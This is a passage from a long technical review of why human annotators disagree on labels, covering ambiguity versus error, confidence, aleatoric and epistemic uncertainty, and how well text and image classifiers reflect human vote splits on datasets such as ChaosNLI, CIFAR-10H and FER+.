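| Ambiguity | Split remains | Split shrinks | Answer may change | Reasons describe different readings |
| Differing beliefs | Split remains | Split remains | Answer usually stays the same | Reasons appeal to different standards |

The two invented items differ most clearly in what happens when the question is clarified. If the sentence becomes "Anna told Maria that Anna had won", nearly everyone will choose Anna, and if it becomes "Anna told Maria that Maria had won", nearly everyone will choose Maria. Annotators could agree on either name, depending on what the writer meant, but no clarification of 17 × 24 would lead careful annotators to answer 398.

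More information does not always reduce disagreement. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) had five people label each of 225 sentence pairs from SNLI, whose first sentences are photo captions. The same five later judged the second sentence against the original photo. Disagreement, measured by average entropy, was 0.47 bits with the caption and 0.54 with the photo, even though a photo can answer questions that its caption leaves open. The difference is small enough to be chance. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85.

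This result doesn't show that ambiguity is hard to clear up. A photo adds new details that people can interpret differently, whereas a good clarification removes one specific doubt. The researchers also chose only pairs that SNLI had labelled neutral, where the caption leaves the most undecided.

Repeated labelling tests whether a person's answers are stable. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators gave numerical judgments about images of events, and some judged the same images again five months later. The rank correlation was 0.788 between a person's earlier and later judgments and 0.673 between different people. People therefore differ from one another in lasting ways, but part of the apparent disagreement comes from individuals being inconsistent with themselves.

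However, a changed answer has at least two explanations. The annotator may have been careless once, or torn between two reasonable answers both times.

### Written reasons and admitted errors

The reasons annotators give for their labels can distinguish difficulty from ambiguity, provided that the annotators write them while labelling rather than reconstructing them later. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of such reasons in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

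At least a month later, the same four people judged whether the explanation in each pair made sense for the label. They saw all the pairs, including their own, without names attached. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error on an item if every annotator who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it.

One item concerns Jesuits in Asia. The first text describes little effort to convert local people, and the second credits the Jesuits with helping to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, with an explanation about a speaker who "does not understand". The explanation looks like a simple mistake, since neither text mentions a speaker and all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected it.

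Another item is harder to classify. In the first text, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second text is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." One annotator chose contradiction because the first text gives a price in cents. The annotator later rejected this explanation, so the label counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators thought the explanation made sense.

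The researchers report that annotators found errors in their own labels on 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). Of the 878 distinct labels the items had between them before the check, 129 (15%) count as errors because everyone who had given them then rejected them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed the labels that annotators had rejected as their own errors. It reached 0.69 when they kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted.

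Some of this rise is built into the method, especially the last step, which removes labels that other annotators reject. Annotators also saw one another's explanations before judging their own, so those who changed their minds may have noticed a mistake, been persuaded by a better argument or given in to the majority. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after annotators reviewed their own labels, and to 1.28 after review by the others. Errors were common, but some items still had more than one label after they were removed.

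Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, looked for causes in the texts instead. They sorted the likely sources of disagreement in 450 ChaosNLI items into ten categories, grouped into three classes. An item could belong to several categories.

- Uncertainty in sentence meaning accounts for about 68% of the category assignments. It includes vague words, such as whether 40,000 counts as "many people" for what seems to be a stadium, and conclusions that are likely but not certain.
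- Gaps in the guidelines account for about 20%. For example, annotators may have to guess whether two mentions of a prime minister refer to the same man.
- Annotator behaviour accounts for about 12%. People often ignore a small addition to a sentence. In one case, 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment although the second sentence had added the words "said the report".

A later paper, *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), renames the largest class "ambiguity in sentence meaning" and argues that models should represent its coexisting readings directly.

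These percentages describe two linguists' judgments of what could divide readers. Jiang and de Marneffe did not ask the original annotators for their reasons and had no separate category for carelessness. People also disagree unusually often about ChaosNLI's MNLI items, so the percentages would probably be different for ordinary data.

The study also found that ambiguity doesn't always produce a split. In one item, annotators judged whether a text stating that technological advances come in waves entails that advances in electronics do. The link is loose because much technology isn't electronic, but 82 of 100 annotators chose entailment. At least 80 annotators agreed on about 18% of the items with a vague or loosely related word. High agreement therefore shows that most people settled on one reading, but the item may still have others.

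### A model of a single label

Survey researchers have long separated what people believe from the errors they make when reporting it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to annotation. It treats each label as the result of five components, shown below with examples adapted from the paper. Here i is the annotator, j is the item and t is the occasion.

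| Component | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μⱼ | Shared meaning of the item | The reading that the population has in common |
| δᵢⱼ | Stable personal interpretation | One person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and another never does |
| βⱼ | Difficulty or ambiguity that affects everyone | "Oh, that's just perfect" might be sincere or sarcastic |
| ρᵢ | An annotator's tendency across items | Someone regularly misses sarcasm |
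| σᵢⱼₜ | Momentary noise | Someone labels a true statement about Venus false on one occasion |

When an item has a single true answer, the personal interpretation δᵢⱼ drops out, and the probability of a correct label is

P(correct) = Φ(μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ)

The function Φ turns the sum of the components into a probability. With the logistic version, Φ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), a total of 0.85 gives the 70% success rate on 17 × 24. An annotator who is better at arithmetic might have a ρ that adds 2, which raises the probability to about 95%. A distraction that subtracts 1 from the original total lowers the probability to 46%.

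For items without a single answer, Chew and colleagues replace μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, which gives each annotator a personal truth. Suppose 30 of the 100 annotators consistently read "she" as Maria. If they were more skilled, they would report that reading more reliably, but they would not switch to Anna. More skilled annotators would therefore move the split on the sum towards 95-5 but leave the split on the sentence at 70-30.

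The model cannot separate difficulty from ambiguity, because βⱼ combines them. A degraded photograph, which is difficult, and a sarcastic remark, which is ambiguous, both enter through that component. Separating the other components requires each person to label the same item more than once. Otherwise, researchers cannot distinguish a stable interpretation from a momentary slip.

Chew and colleagues tested the approach on the VariErr data, and their results depended on what counted as an error. When an error meant a label that departed from the consensus, items varied much more than annotators did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the scale inside Φ). When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, annotators varied much more than items did (1.19 and 0.05). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error under the first definition, but about a third lower odds under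 the second. Annotators who departed from the consensus on these items mostly stood by their answers.

The nine-fold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to decide which items were ambiguous. The reversal is more informative, and it suggests that many votes that look like mistakes when compared with the majority label are views the annotators still hold.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit personal truths better than a single shared truth, but their third analysis supports this less clearly. They modelled whether one annotator accepted another's label and explanation, and divided the variance among four sources. Their criterion for personal truths was that the variance from labellers and from particular pairs of people should be much larger than the variance from items. The estimates were 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items.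 The largest estimate, 1.16, was for how readily each judge accepted explanations, which may reflect leniency rather than a different understanding of the text. All the estimates come from only four annotators.

### Two confident groups or many people in doubt

Even when an item is ambiguous and nobody has made a mistake, the same votes can arise in two ways. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* with Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. Asked how the painting makes them feel, half the viewers choose contentment and half choose sadness. This split could come from a population in which half the viewers see a peaceful night and feel content, while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad. It could also come from a population in which every viewer is torn between the two feelings.

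A prediction of 50% for each answer matches both populations perfectly. The difference appears only when something is known about the person answering. Let Y be a viewer's choice and B the belief, or interpretation, behind it. The mutual information between them measures how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; B) = H(Y) − H(Y | B)

H(Y) is the entropy of the votes, which is 1 bit in both populations. H(Y | B) is the average entropy that remains once the viewer's belief is known. With two confident groups, the belief determines the answer, so H(Y | B) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. When all viewers are torn in the same way, knowing a viewer's belief doesn't help predict the vote, so H(Y | B) is still 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

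The mutual information is 1 bit only if each group is completely certain. If 90% of each group chose its favoured answer, the remaining entropy would be 0.47 bits and the mutual information would be 0.53 bits. At 80%, the mutual information would be 0.28 bits. Real populations can fall anywhere between the two extremes.

Li and colleagues show that mutual information is also the log loss added by making one prediction for everyone instead of using each viewer's belief. With two certain groups, a pooled prediction of 50% has a log loss of 1 bit per vote, while a prediction that uses the viewer's belief has a loss of 0. Standard training methods score one prediction against one vote at a time, so they receive the same signal from both populations. The paper proposes training models to predict the separate beliefs as well as the votes.

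Demographic labels recover only part of this information. If each of the two certain groups has its own label but 30% of viewers carry the wrong one, knowing a viewer's label reduces uncertainty by only 0.12 of the 1 bit. On one landscape painting in the study, 80% of annotators working in Arabic chose awe and all of those working in Chinese chose contentment, but each painting had few annotators per language.

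Jiang and de Marneffe found a similar distinction in sentence pairs. One text reads "It's absurd but I can't help it. Sir James nodded again", and annotators judged whether it entails that Sir James thinks it's absurd. The nod makes this likely but doesn't prove it. Of 100 annotators, 63 chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. They may have roughly agreed on the probability and differed only in which label they gave it. Other items can be read in more than one way, and each annotator may be sure of the answer under one reading, so the votes show how many people chose each reading. Jiang and de Marneffe suggested collecting ratings or written explanations to test which of these is happening.

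### What annotators' own confidence adds

People should report low confidence when they split because many are in doubt, but high confidence when they split into two groups that are each sure of their answer. The photo-and-caption study by Riedler and colleagues provides some evidence, because annotators rated their confidence in every label from 1 to 6.

With captions, people's average confidence was 5.39 on the 105 items where all five agreed. It fell to 4.94 on items with one dissenter and to 4.67 on the 39 items with a 3-to-2 split. The photo versions gave almost the same figures, 5.41, 5.00 and 4.76. Even on contested items, average confidence stayed well above the middle of the scale. These results suggest that people split more because they interpreted the items differently than because they were unsure, although both probably contribute.

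These averages can hide differences within an item. A mean of 4.6 could come from three people who answered 5 and two who answered 4, so the minority may have been less sure. A rating of 5 also doesn't correspond to any known probability. Three of the study's 21 annotators were among its authors. Writing an explanation for every label may also have made people feel more certain.

Confidence also doesn't reflect differences in reasoning. On the items where disagreement changed between caption and photo, the researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair written by one person. In 157 pairs, the person kept the same label but gave a different reason.

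Annotators can also be confident but often wrong, as Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025) point out in *Subjective Logic Encodings*. They treat low confidence and low reliability as signs of labelling error, and disagreement as a sign of uncertainty in the item. These categories can overlap, since a borderline item can also make a good annotator unsure. They knew of no real dataset that recorded confidence, reliability and disagreement together, so they used artificial data to test how well their method could recover the true distribution from all three.

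### Irreducible and knowledge-related uncertainty

Statisticians draw a related distinction for models. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with unlimited training data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. If a classifier predicts how people will label a face, its uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from disagreement between viewers and epistemic when it comes from a lack of similar faces in the training data.

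The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty doesn't match the one between difficult and ambiguous items. For a student working out 17 × 24, uncertainty about the answer is epistemic, because a calculation removes it. For a model that predicts a random annotator's answer, the 30% who choose 398 are part of the aleatoric uncertainty, just like the 30% who choose Maria for the ambiguous sentence. Even a perfect separation of the two kinds of uncertainty would therefore not distinguish these two items.

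To estimate the two parts, researchers compare several versions of a model. If version k gives the predicted distribution pₖ and p̄ is the average over all K versions, then

total = H(p̄)

aleatoric = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

epistemic = total − aleatoric

Suppose two versions of a model each give two labels 50%. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one version instead gives the first label 100% and the other gives the second label 100%, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. The calculation is the same as for the painting, with versions of a model in place of groups of viewers. The results need separate interpretations, though, because versions that had learned the votes on the painting correctly would all predict 50-50 for both populations, and the uncertainty would be aleatoric in both cases.

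Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration*, tested the separation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on the faces in FER+. They created different versions of one network by randomly switching off parts of it during prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.30 with the probability that two annotators would disagree. Epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

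In their examples, faces with high aleatoric uncertainty had divided annotators or were hard to see. Faces with high epistemic uncertainty included dark-skinned people and a face turned away from the camera, even where almost all annotators agreed. The researchers attribute this to the network's earlier training on photographs that mostly showed white celebrities. A single uncertainty score could have made these faces look ambiguous when the problem was a lack of similar training data.

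Inoshita and Ueno (2026) found a much less clear separation in a newer study, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*. They trained five networks on FER+ from different random starting points. Human disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.66 with aleatoric uncertainty and 0.59 with epistemic uncertainty. The difference is statistically reliable, but both kinds of uncertainty largely rise and fall with human disagreement.

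The correlations from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the studies use different statistics and measures of disagreement. The networks were also trained differently, the five newer ones on majority labels and the 2019 one on the annotators' votes. Networks trained on single labels may place the boundary between two emotions differently, and would then disagree with one another on the same faces that divide people. This could explain the high epistemic correlation, though neither study tested it.

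Inoshita and Ueno also checked whether epistemic uncertainty could identify images unlike the training data, such as blurred or noisy faces. They measured the probability that an altered image would get a higher uncertainty score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.599 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.587 for aleatoric uncertainty, so epistemic uncertainty had almost no advantage, although it is the part meant to detect unfamiliar images. It scored higher, 0.754, on 176 pictures that did not show faces.

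The separation still had some practical value. The researchers set a threshold that rejected 70% of altered images and counted how many ambiguous but unaltered faces the system kept. It kept 18.0% using epistemic uncertainty, compared with 9.8% using ordinary confidence. Even with epistemic uncertainty, though, it rejected 82% of the ambiguous faces it was supposed to keep.

### What should confidence express?

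A prediction of 70% can mean either that the model is 70% confident its answer is right or that it predicts 70% of people would choose that label, according to *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024). Standard explanations of calibration allow both readings, because they often don't specify whether the event that should happen 70% of the time is a correct answer from the model or a vote from an annotator.

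The two readings require different numbers for the arithmetic problem. If the model is reliable at arithmetic, it should give someone who needs the product of 17 and 24 the answer 408 with close to 100% confidence. A teacher who wants to know how many students will make a mistake needs the 70-30 split. A model that gives 408 a probability of only 70% matches the votes but is underconfident in the correct answer.

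The 70-30 split over the sentence about Anna and Maria reflects two reasonable readings, and a model that was 100% confident in Anna would hide one of them. A useful system could report both readings or ask which woman the writer meant. When people apply different standards, as they do when judging offensive remarks, the overall shares are accurate but don't show who holds each view. When a split comes from careless votes, reproducing it would improve a model's score against the recorded label distribution without making its answers more useful.

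The purpose of the labels also matters. Baan and colleagues point to a distinction between datasets that describe people's different beliefs and those that prescribe one standard for everyone. If a company defines exactly what counts as a prohibited comment, a dissenting annotator may have misapplied the rule. The model's confidence should then be the probability that it applied the rule correctly.

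They respond to the conflict by arguing that trustworthy systems need both kinds of information, but that we shouldn't expect one predicted distribution to provide both. They would use the predicted distribution for human votes and estimate the model's own errors separately, for example with a second model trained to predict mistakes, several versions of the same model, or a measure of how far an item lies from the training data. Ordinary training produces a single function from items to probabilities, with no way to represent uncertainty about whether that function is right.

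The emotion studies support treating the ability to predict where people will split as separate from the ability to detect unfamiliar images. Inoshita and Ueno also trained a classifier on the annotators' label distributions. Its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.67 with human disagreement, slightly higher than that of the aleatoric uncertainty from the five-network system, but it detected altered images at close to chance, at 0.526. In the 2019 study, epistemic uncertainty picked out unfamiliar faces but had no correlation with human disagreement.

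## Are trained classifiers less confident where people split?

Most classifiers learn from one label per item, so their training data don't show which items annotators disagreed on. They are still somewhat less confident on those items, for both text and images, but their probabilities are often far from the shares of annotators who chose each label. Two recent studies of image classifiers conclude that confidence mostly doesn't follow human disagreement, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

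### Nine text classifiers on ChaosNLI

When Nie and colleagues released ChaosNLI in 2020, they compared its human votes with the predictions of nine text classifiers, including BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the JSD. For reference, they also compared the votes with a baseline that gives every label the same probability, and with a second panel of people, who gave 100 new labels to each of 200 random items from each part of the dataset.

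| Distance from the original 100 votes (lower is better) | αNLI | SNLI part | MNLI part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Closest of the nine classifiers | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Second panel of people | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

On the MNLI part, all nine classifiers were slightly further from the votes than a baseline that gives every label equal probability. On the other two parts, the best classifier beat that baseline but was still about four to five times as far from the votes as the second panel was. The αNLI result is especially useful because the researchers did not select those items for disagreement.

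These distances measure how close a classifier's probabilities are to the split in human labels, not whether its confidence falls as disagreement rises. A classifier that gave every label the same probability on every item couldn't tell contested items from the rest, but it would score well on a set of contested items because its probabilities would never be far from an even split. The MNLI result therefore doesn't show that the classifiers failed to identify the items people disagreed on most.

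Nie and colleagues sorted the items by the entropy of their votes and divided them into groups of similar size. Accuracy fell from about 90% in the groups with the most agreement to about 50% in those with the least, where some classifiers did worse than chance. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the majority label of a closely split item is unstable. If 52% of people would choose one label and 48% another, the second label would come out ahead in about 31% of new votes by 100 people. The second panel's majority label differed from the original on 14% of the MNLI items.

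Nie and colleagues also found no apparent correlation between a classifier's accuracy and how closely its probabilities matched the human votes. DistilBERT had the lowest accuracy on the SNLI and MNLI parts but the best KL divergence on both. KL divergence heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a weak classifier can score well by spreading its probabilities widely.

In the paper's Jensen-Shannon distance figures, however, the rank correlation between the nine classifiers' accuracy and their closeness to the human label distribution is 0.97 on αNLI, 0.73 on the SNLI part and −0.10 on the MNLI part. Many αNLI items have nearly unanimous votes, so a classifier that confidently picks the right label is also close to the label distribution. On contested items, high confidence in the majority label increases a classifier's distance from that distribution, even when the label is right.

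### Do text classifiers pick out the contested items?

Kohli trained a DeBERTa classifier only on majority labels and tested whether it was less confident on items where people disagreed more. On held-out ChaosNLI items, the entropy of its predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with the entropy of the human votes. When Kohli repeated the experiment on DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people, the correlation was 0.44.

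A weaker classifier had a much lower entropy correlation on the same kind of data. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained only a small network on top of a text model with fixed weights. When trained on majority labels, this classifier reached 52% accuracy on ChaosNLI, compared with 77% for Kohli's, and its entropy correlation was only 0.13. The same method gave a correlation of 0.33 on a politeness dataset. A low correlation can therefore result from a model learning the task poorly, as well as from its training labels.

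Classifiers of offensive language also tend to be more confident on posts whose labels people agree on more. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained classifiers on aggregated labels from three collections of social media posts. The correlations between confidence and agreement rate were 0.37, 0.44 and 0.45, although the posts had only about two to five labels each.

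Anand and colleagues define confidence differently, which affects how these numbers should be read. They take the probability a model gives to the recorded label, rather than to its own top label, and average it over all rounds of training. A model that confidently predicts a different label therefore scores low. Labels based on a few split votes are often unreliable, so some of the correlation may come from models confidently predicting a different label.

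### Eight image classifiers

In the most detailed study of images, Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight pretrained image networks from the ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 families on CIFAR-10's single labels or FER+'s majority labels. They then compared the networks' predictions with the human votes on the test images. The table shows the rank correlation between the entropy of each network's predictions and the entropy of the votes.

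| Network | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MobileNetV3 Small | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| MobileNetV3 Large | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Average entropy of all eight | 0.36 | 0.57 |

Using softmax confidence instead of entropy gave almost the same results, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the eight networks' entropies worked slightly better than using the best single network's entropy.

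Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the match is closer on FER+ because its training labels come from several annotators, while CIFAR-10's do not. But people also disagree much more on FER+ than on CIFAR-10H. A wider range of disagreement makes a correlation easier to detect, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training labels.

The researchers also counted how often all the people agreed and how often all the networks agreed. Each network's top label counted as one vote, so every image had eight model votes.

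| Human votes | Networks unanimous | Networks divided | Share with networks divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, unanimous | 3,310 | 255 | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10H, divided | 5,044 | 1,391 | 21.6% |
| FER+, unanimous | 815 | 186 | 18.6% |
| FER+, divided | 1,195 | 1,376 | 53.5% |

Their main finding is that people disagreed but the networks agreed on 50.4% of the images in CIFAR-10H and 33.5% of those in FER+. They conclude that agreement between models doesn't separate the images people disagree about from the rest.

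The last column contradicts the strong form of that conclusion. On both datasets, the networks were about three times as likely to disagree with each other on images where people disagreed as on images where people agreed. If a system sent a person every CIFAR-10H image on which the networks disagreed, 85% of those images would be ones that people had also disagreed on, compared with 64% of all images. On FER+, the figures are 88% and 72%. But on CIFAR-10H, the system would miss almost four-fifths of the images that Singh and Pakrashi count as contested.

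### One stray vote among 51

That count of contested images depends on a very strict definition of agreement, because one stray vote among about 51 makes a CIFAR-10H image contested. If annotators slipped on 1% of votes, about 40% of clear images would no longer be unanimous. At 2%, only 36% (0.98⁵¹) would stay unanimous, which is almost exactly the share that Singh and Pakrashi observed.

This match shows that unanimity is a poor test of whether an image is contested. Peterson and colleagues' attention checks removed only the least careful annotators, so people who made occasional slips stayed in the data. Not every split in CIFAR-10H is a slip, though, because some images divide people much more evenly than random slips could.

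The size of the disagreements also suggests that many are trivial. On Singh and Pakrashi's scale, one dissenting vote out of 51 gives an entropy of 0.042, and two dissenting votes for the same label give 0.072. Most of the images they count as contested fall well below the average of 0.075, so typically only one or two people dissented. The networks were unanimous on 5,044 images where people were not, and they chose the recorded label on all but 8 of them.

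Other definitions give very different counts. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) cites earlier work that found high disagreement on only about 30% of CIFAR-10H images. Its own experiment used the 886 images with an entropy of at least 0.25, about 9% of the dataset.

This objection applies less to FER+. With ten votes per image, annotators would have to slip about 12% of the time for slips alone to reduce the share of unanimous images to 28%. Most of the disagreement about faces is therefore probably real.

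A second problem with the four-way table is that it compares eight model votes with up to 51 human votes. If 5% of people would choose a different label for an image, eight randomly chosen people would all agree 66% of the time, but 51 would all agree only 7% of the time. Even if the networks had voted like randomly chosen people, they would have been unanimous far more often than the annotators.

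Top labels also leave out the probabilities being tested. If people split 70 to 30 and all eight networks predict 70% and 30%, every network's top label is still the majority label. This would count as a failure in the table, even though each network's prediction matches the human split. The correlations don't have this flaw, because they use the networks' full probabilities.

### What remains above a confidence of 0.95

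Singh and Pakrashi also tested a common deployment rule, which accepts an answer when average confidence exceeds 0.95. The rule accepted 84.0% of CIFAR-10H images and 49.1% of FER+ images. The networks almost always agreed with one another on the accepted images, but human entropy averaged 0.057 on CIFAR-10H and 0.156 on FER+. Singh and Pakrashi conclude that most of the images people found ambiguous exceed the threshold.

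The threshold looks better when the accepted images are compared with the rest, because it did send the more contested images to review. The overall averages imply that human entropy below the threshold was about 0.17 on CIFAR-10H, roughly three times the level above it, and about 0.33 on FER+, roughly twice the level above it.

The remaining disagreement is also smaller than it may seem. On CIFAR-10H, the average entropy of 0.057 falls between the values for one and two dissenters out of 51. On FER+, the average of 0.156 matches one dissenter out of ten. If a typical image had the average entropy, agreement would be about 97% on CIFAR-10H and 90% on FER+, so confidence above 95% would be roughly right for the first and somewhat too high for the second. But these averages could include a few evenly split images, which a reviewer would most want to see.

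### Six uncertainty methods on three datasets

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) reach a more negative conclusion in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*. They compared six ways of estimating uncertainty. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10H and on CIFAR-N, another relabelled version of the CIFAR images, and a larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet-16H, which contains 4,800 photographs with added visual noise. The ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs and then classified the noisy ones that people had labelled.

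Five of the six methods gave similar correlations with the entropy of human votes: 0.21 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10H, 0.30 to 0.35 on ImageNet-16H and almost exactly 0 on CIFAR-N. The sixth, which estimates only epistemic uncertainty, stayed below 0.1 on all three datasets. The correlations on two of the datasets are better described as weak than absent, because they were statistically significant in the paper's own tests. Mendes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is no significant correlation between human and model uncertainty.

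They also report no clear pattern when they group the images by whether the human and model answers were correct. For the same five methods, however, a network's uncertainty was almost unrelated to human disagreement when people were right and the network was wrong. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation for these images was between 0.00 and 0.05, compared with about 0.2 when both were right. ImageNet-16H shows a similar gap. People may have disagreed less about the images that only the network got wrong, which would also lower the correlation.

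### What few votes do to a correlation

A noisy human measure lowers every correlation with it. Classical test theory gives the size of this effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √R

Here R is the reliability of the human measure, the share of its variation that reflects real differences between items. The square root of R is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation we can expect from even a perfect model. More annotators per item raise this ceiling.

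In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,669 ratings of how safe streets looked in 494 photographs. Their classifier's correlation with the ratings was 0.26, but disagreement between raters limited the highest possible correlation to 0.74. The classifier still fell well short of that ceiling, but by less than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

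Neither of the two image studies reports a ceiling. Kohli's correlations between small samples of votes and the full ChaosNLI vote give a rough guide. They were 0.44 for 3 votes, 0.74 for 10 and 0.85 for 20. When Kohli tested a classifier against 20 held-out annotators, the correlation was 0.425, close to the formula's prediction of 0.41, which is the classifier's correlation with the full vote (0.487) multiplied by 0.85.

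Applying the ChaosNLI factor for ten votes to FER+ would raise the single-network correlations from 0.42–0.55 to 0.56–0.75. This adjustment is probably too large, because FER+ contains clear faces as well as contested ones, and with that wider range a few stray votes change the order of the images less. ImageNet-16H has about four to six votes per image, so its correlation of 0.35 could rise to anywhere between 0.47, using the ChaosNLI factor for ten votes, and 0.80, using the factor for three.

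On CIFAR-10H, the main problem is that human agreement varies little from image to image. *CROWDLAB* (2022), which introduces a method for combining annotators' labels, describes agreement on the full dataset as unrealistically high for a typical annotation project. When most images have zero, one or two dissenting votes, their ranking by agreement depends heavily on individual annotators' accidental mistakes. Singh and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing 1,103 images spread more evenly across levels of disagreement. Their classifier trained on majority labels had a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.22 for the standard ResNet-18 that Mendes and colleagues tested on ordinary CIFAR-10H images. The networks also differed, so the choice of images may explain only part of the gap.

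The small number of votes per image can't fully explain the result on CIFAR-N. Wei, Zhu and colleagues collected three labels per image for its CIFAR-10 version, introduced in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), so the human entropy can take only three values: 0 when all three labels agree, 0.92 bits when one differs and 1.58 bits when all differ. But multiplying the CIFAR-10H correlation of 0.22 by the factor for three votes gives a correlation of about 0.10, which should be easy to detect in thousands of images.

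One possible explanation is that the annotations were paired with the wrong images. TensorFlow's release notes for the CIFAR-10 version record a correction to how the two were matched. Pairing each image with another image's votes would produce a correlation near 0. Nothing shows that this error affected Mendes and colleagues, but a result so different from those on the other two datasets is only weak evidence against a match between confidence and human agreement.

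### How close are the probabilities to the human shares?

Correcting for noise makes the match in order look stronger, but it barely changes the match in level on ChaosNLI, where 100 votes per item leave little sampling error. For images, Peterson and colleagues measured ordinarily trained networks against the CIFAR-10H votes and found a log loss of 0.82 for a ResNet and 0.47 for ResNeXt, a newer design. An exact copy of the votes would score about 0.17, the votes' average entropy. A few very confident mistakes can add a lot to log loss, so the networks' probabilities may still have been close to the human shares on most images.

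Surprisingly, models answering visual questions seem to match people better where people are less sure. Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2024), in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, tested two models, BEiT3 and the older LXMERT, on questions about photographs. Ten people had answered each question and said whether they were confident in their answer (yes, maybe or no). The researchers converted these replies to 1, 0.5 and 0.01, removed questions with only one distinct answer, and split the rest into three equal groups by average confidence.

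BEiT3's accuracy fell from 92% in the group where people were most confident to 76% in the group where they were least confident, but its total variation distance from the human distribution improved slightly, from 0.455 to 0.416. LXMERT's accuracy likewise fell from 76% to 58%, while its distance improved from 0.454 to 0.439.

However, Lan and colleagues weight each answer by the average confidence of the people who gave it, regardless of how many people gave it, so these distances do not measure how closely a model matches the votes. Suppose eight people answer green, one yellow and one blue, all with full confidence. The three answers then receive equal weight. A model that copied the votes exactly, with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, would be 0.47 away from this target, slightly farther than BEiT3's average in the most confident group, where questions had about three distinct answers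 each.

Kohli compared classifier probabilities with the votes themselves and found the opposite pattern. The probabilities from the classifier trained on majority labels were furthest from the human vote shares on the items where people split most. The average KL divergence was 0.158 on the third of items with the least disagreement, 0.222 on the middle third and 0.299 on the third with the most.

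## Does training on majority labels destroy the match?

Training on majority labels pushes a classifier's probability for the majority label above the share of people who chose it, and the error is largest on the items that divide people most. Training also weakens the match between how items rank by confidence and how they rank by human agreement, but does not eliminate it. "Destroy" is usually the wrong word for another reason too, since most classifiers don't match human agreement when training begins.

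### Where the loss is lowest

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the log loss of their predictions against a training target. For an item with two labels, let t be the target for label A and q the model's probability for A:

L(q) = −t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −t/q + (1 − t)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = t. Suppose 70% of people would choose A.

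- With a soft label, t is 0.7, so the loss is lowest at q = 0.7.
- With one randomly drawn annotator's label, t is 1 in 70% of draws and 0 in the rest. The average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), the same formula as for the soft label, so its lowest point is also 0.7.
- With the majority label, t is 1. The loss is −log q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1.

Raising q from 0.7 to 0.99 increases the soft-label loss from 0.61 to 1.39 but cuts the majority-label loss from 0.36 to 0.01. In their case for collecting CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues argue that the majority label is the best target only if nobody would choose any other label.

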